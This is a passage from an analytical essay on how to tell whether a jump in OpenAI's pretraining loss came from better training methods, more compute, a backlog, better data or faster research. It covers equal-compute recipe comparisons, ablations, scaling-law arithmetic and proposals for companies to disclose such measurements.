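One source of progress may have taken over at the right speed to keep the total on trend because a company moves people and chips to wherever it expects the largest gain. When reasoning training was effective and needed few resources, OpenAI had less reason to repair its pretraining. As further gains from reasoning training required more resources, pretraining became the better investment. This would keep total progress steadier than progress from either source, and would also explain why pretraining improved so suddenly after long neglect.

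### A test in 2027

If a backlog caused the improvement, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up. If OpenAI has become permanently better at pretraining, it should keep falling at close to the new rate. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the internal model's 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach those levels at very different times:

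| Yearly fall in loss | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156, the rate since February 2026 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.057, the average since November 2022 | June 2027 | October 2027 |
| 0.022, METR's rate before 2026 | spring 2028 | spring 2029 |

A loss near 0.68 by March would be hard to explain as the end of a two-year backlog. A slower fall would be harder to interpret, because equal reductions in loss take more compute as the loss approaches its floor, and safety commitments may delay training runs. A new base model also arrives in a single step, so one result a few months early or late would not be conclusive.

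## What evidence would show that better training methods caused a jump

OpenAI's loss curve gives one number per model and no training compute, so it fits several explanations. The recent fall could come from a measurement artefact, larger training runs, a backlog, a new method, better data or more research effort. Each cause, acting alone, should leave somewhat different traces:

| Cause | Size of the jump | Timing | Persistence | Other companies |
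|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement artefact | Differs from test to test | Starts when the test, the tokens or the mix of training text changes | A single step | No jump, unless they changed the same thing |
| More training compute | What the old scaling curve predicts | Starts with the first larger run | Lasts while compute keeps growing faster | Similar gains if they buy similar chips |
| Released backlog | Several years of normal gains multiplied together | Follows a pause | Returns to the old rate | No jump, unless they paused too |
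| New method | Anything from small to very large | Soon after the discovery | A single jump, or a faster trend if the method helps more in larger runs | They catch up once they learn of it or rediscover it |
| Better data | Largest on tests that resemble the new data | Starts with the first model trained on it | Lasts while the data keep improving | Depends on whether they can buy or make similar data |
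| More research effort | Many small gains | Builds up over months | Lasts while effort keeps growing | Similar gains if they have similar staff, chips and AI assistants |

The better methods behind a jump may be new discoveries or a backlog of older ones. Training experiments can show that the methods caused the jump, but we need the dates of the discoveries to tell whether research had sped up.

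A measurement artefact is the easiest cause to check, because nobody has to train another model. The company can test its old and new models on several kinds of text written after it finished training both. It should divide the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens, so that a change in how the models split text into tokens doesn't affect the comparison. If the new model is much better at predicting code but no better at predicting news or novels, the mix of training text probably explains the gain. If it is no better on any of these texts, something was wrong with the original test.

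### Training both recipes with the same compute

To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, a company would have to train models from scratch with both its old and its new recipe (the model's design, training settings and data), using equal compute. It could train each recipe at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the compute of its latest full run. These three runs would use about 11% of the full run's compute for each recipe, or 22% for both. The company would still have to extrapolate from a tenth of the compute to the full amount.

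The result is a compute multiplier for each scale. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), where the new recipe with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old recipe with compute C. If the old recipe needs 10^23 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2 × 10^22, f is 5 at that scale.

The comparison is fair only if the company tunes both recipes equally well. An old recipe tested with settings chosen for the new one will look worse than it is. The best learning rate, for instance, changes with the size and design of the model, so Gundlach and colleagues tuned it separately for each design and estimated how it should change with size.

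If the data changed as well, the company needs to test at least four combinations, pairing each model design with each dataset. Patel and Han used a larger grid of this kind and repeated runs from different random starting points to reduce noise. A fixed effect for the recipe plus a fixed effect for the data explained 88% of the variance in scores. At this small scale, then, improvements to the models and the data mostly worked independently of each other.

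### A shifted curve or a steeper one

Comparing two training recipes at one scale can't show what kind of improvement the company has made. On logarithmic axes, each recipe's reducible loss falls in a straight line as compute increases. Some improvements move the whole line sideways, so the new recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Others make the line steeper, so the proportion saved grows with the size of the run.

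Suppose the old recipe has an exponent of 0.05. One new recipe has the same exponent but is three times as efficient. Another has an exponent of 0.06, so its efficiency multiplier over the old recipe grows with compute C as C^(0.06/0.05 − 1), or C^0.2.

| Compute used by the new recipe (FLOP) | 10^20 | 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier with a parallel shift | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
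| Multiplier with a steeper curve | 1.2 | 3 | 7.5 | 19 |

The two recipes perform equally well at 10^22 FLOP, but a parallel shift produces a one-time jump, while a steeper curve also speeds up later progress. If the company makes its training runs four times larger every year, the steeper recipe improves each year as much as the old one would have if compute had grown about 5.3 times (4^1.2).

Gundlach and colleagues found both patterns in their experiments. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. But the changes made to transformers after 2017 hardly affected the slope of the line.

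A third pattern is a gain that appears only above a certain scale, as with the corrected advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that the gain from this correction is almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP but about tenfold or more at frontier scales, so a company that compared the old and corrected advice only at the smaller scale would have missed it.

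### Removing one change at a time

Once the company knows that its new recipe is better, it can look for the changes that made it better. The usual method is ablation, which means removing one change at a time and measuring how much efficiency drops. The company can also start from the old recipe and add one change at a time. The two methods can give very different answers when changes interact.

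Suppose changes A and B together make training three times as efficient. If they overlap because both fix the same problem, either one alone gives most of the benefit. If they are matched, each works well only with the other.

| | Overlapping changes | Matched changes |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe with only A, or only B | 2 times as efficient | 1.2 times |
| Old recipe with both | 3 times | 3 times |
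| Estimate from adding each alone | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.4 |
| Estimate from removing each alone | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.3 | 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.3 |

With two changes, the true total always lies between the two estimates. With more changes it may fall outside them, so the company also has to compare the complete old recipe with the complete new one. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 training runs at each scale. The components that Gundlach and colleagues tested seem to have behaved more like matched changes, since removing them separately gave an estimated total gain of 21.7 times over the LSTM, when the true gain was 7.9 times.

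Methods interact with compute too. In Davidson's invented example of a tenfold rise in effective compute, the new methods contribute a factor of 2.5 if measured at the old scale, leaving 4 for the larger run, or 3.3 if measured at the new scale, leaving 3. Both divisions are valid, so a company should publish both.

The larger scale is relevant for explaining a past jump, because the company used the methods at that scale. Davidson recommends the smaller scale for predicting what research could achieve if computing power stopped growing. He guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains are based on the calculation that gives the higher figure.

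The difference is small if a company compares recipes every few months, as Davidson thinks AI companies probably do. Compute grows little between comparisons, and once both recipes include a method, its growing advantage no longer counts as a new gain. If compute grows fourfold a year, the advantage of mixture of experts in Davidson's example would grow by only about 4% in three months.

### A worked example

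Companies rarely publish such tests, so outsiders have to use the loss to estimate how much the methods contributed. Suppose a company's new model has a reducible loss 10% lower than last year's. The old recipe would have needed (1/0.9)^(1/a) times the compute to reach the same loss, where a is the scaling law's exponent. That is 8.2 times if a is 0.05 and 2.9 times if a is 0.10.

If the company used four times as much compute, then in the first case better methods must account for the remaining factor of 8.2/4, or about 2.1. In the second case, the old recipe with four times the compute would have cut the reducible loss by 13%, so the new model is slightly worse than expected. The same 10% fall is therefore evidence of either better methods or a disappointing training run, depending on an exponent that outsiders usually don't know.

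| Growth in training compute | Needed from methods if a = 0.05 | If a = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 times | 2.7 | none |
| 4 times | 2.1 | none |
| 8 times | almost none | none |

If compute grew fourfold, better methods account for some of the jump only if the scaling exponent is below 0.076. The small transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained had an exponent of 0.093, at which compute alone would account for the whole jump, but a frontier company's scaling curve could be quite different.

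Outside estimates of compute are also rough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the growth in compute spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. That spending also covers experiments and serving customers, and a dollar buys more computing as chips improve, so the compute in a company's largest training run could have grown much faster or slower than its spending.

### Two years of research in one release

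An equal-compute test can attribute a jump to methods correctly and still mislead people about the speed of research. In this example, researchers make training three times as efficient every year, but the company doesn't train a new base model in year 2:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the methods researchers know | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Efficiency of the methods in the released model | 1 | 1 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
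| Released model's gain over the previous year | – | none | 9 times | 3 times | 3 times |

In year 3 the test would find a ninefold gain because two years of research progress would show up in a single year. If the company had also kept its training run the same size while its available compute grew fourfold a year, it could use 16 times as much compute in year 3. Effective compute would then rise 144-fold in one year, compared with the normal 12-fold, even though neither research nor the supply of chips had sped up.

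To tell a backlog from faster research, the company would have to date each improvement in its ablations. This is difficult because an idea may work in a small experiment two years before anyone gets it to work in a large run, and the engineering in between is research too. The most useful record would give the dates of both the first successful small test and the first successful large one. If most of the gain came from ideas that had passed the small test before the pause ended, a backlog is the better explanation. If most of it came from ideas less than a year old, research probably sped up.

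Such a record for Spud and the models after it would test gw's account of OpenAI directly.

### What outsiders can realistically get

Dated ablations at equal compute would be the best evidence, since they can separate every cause in the table except perhaps research effort. A company can still use a weak old recipe as the baseline or report only the scales at which the new recipe looks good, so an outside auditor should see the complete results.

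The next kind of evidence is audited compute figures. Combined with a loss curve and the old recipe's scaling curve, they would settle most of the questions in the worked example. An auditor can check them fairly easily by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran and the share of their capacity in use. The result should roughly equal six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. The figures can't be used to tell when the company discovered its methods.

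The best public test of whether a change lasts is to wait for later models, provided that analysts count independent training runs rather than versions of the same model. Two models on METR's chart of Anthropic's progress have the same dates as public models, and dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of one pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Treating such versions as separate evidence would make a trend look better established than it is.

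Rivals' progress is harder to interpret. If several companies speed up within a few months, they probably share a cause, such as new chips or AI assistance. If only one does, a backlog or a secret method is more likely. But companies can adopt the same method at different times, as nostalgebraist suggests happened with reasoning training. A rival can also use distillation to match a model's scores without learning how its developer trained it.

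A model's size and price give only hints about what caused a jump. A large improvement at the same size and price suggests better methods or data, while a much more expensive model suggests a larger run. However, companies seldom publish sizes, and prices include a profit margin. A company using mixture of experts can also add many parameters without using more of them for each token, so the cost of an answer rises only slightly. Chip rental prices are another indirect sign. Todd argues that they should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip then does more valuable work. Growing customer demand could also raise them.

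Staff interviews are the weakest evidence of how large an effect was, but they can help explain what happened. A researcher may remember that an idea went unused for a year, which no benchmark could reveal. Staff estimates of productivity are less reliable. Chan, Padarath and colleagues, who study AI governance, warn that people may exaggerate the benefit of a new tool at first and underestimate it once they are used to it. People may also stop counting tasks that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of those tasks as part of the job.

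### Proposals to publish the measurements

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 measures of how far AI is automating AI research and what effects this has. One of these, the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score, is the closest to an equal-compute test. They consider it fairly feasible, although accurate figures may require training extra models that the company will never use. They also acknowledge that it can't separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs. Ablations would still be needed to explain a jump.

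Some of their other measures would help measure research effort, including the number of researchers on each team, how they spend their time, and how a company divides its compute between activities. If a pretraining team's share of the compute doubled just before a jump, that would be a strong clue.

Anthropic's September 2026 proposal covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic published initial figures for all three and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. That access might let them check an ablation, but none of the three measures shows how much training methods have improved. Davidson wants companies to publish the comparisons of old and new recipes.

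Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a plan in which companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wait at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits could create new backlogs of unused training improvements. Lorica summarizes an objection from Anthropic that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. If they then used all of these improvements as soon as they could pass the limit, the next loss curve would show another sudden jump.

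The main objection to disclosure is that it helps competitors. Pachocki admits that the loss figures give rivals a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. Anthropic gave the same kind of reason for removing much of the evidence from METR's assessment. The objection is stronger for ablations than for loss curves, because rivals could copy the methods listed in an ablation, whereas a loss curve shows them how far ahead a company is. Rivals would learn that there was something valuable to find even from an entry that read only "one change, tenfold gain".

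Chan and colleagues suggest reporting sensitive measures confidentially to governments or combining them across the industry. Confidential reports could work here, but combined figures would hide a jump at one company. Combined figures might also protect little, because if three companies published an average, each could use its own figure to work out the average of the other two.

Don't Worry About the Vase argues that loss figures don't have to be comparable between companies at first, because the trend across one company's models matters most. Ablations don't have to be comparable at first either. Each company could compare its new recipe only with its own old one, and an auditor could publish how much of the gain came from compute, from data and from methods less than a year old, without naming the methods.
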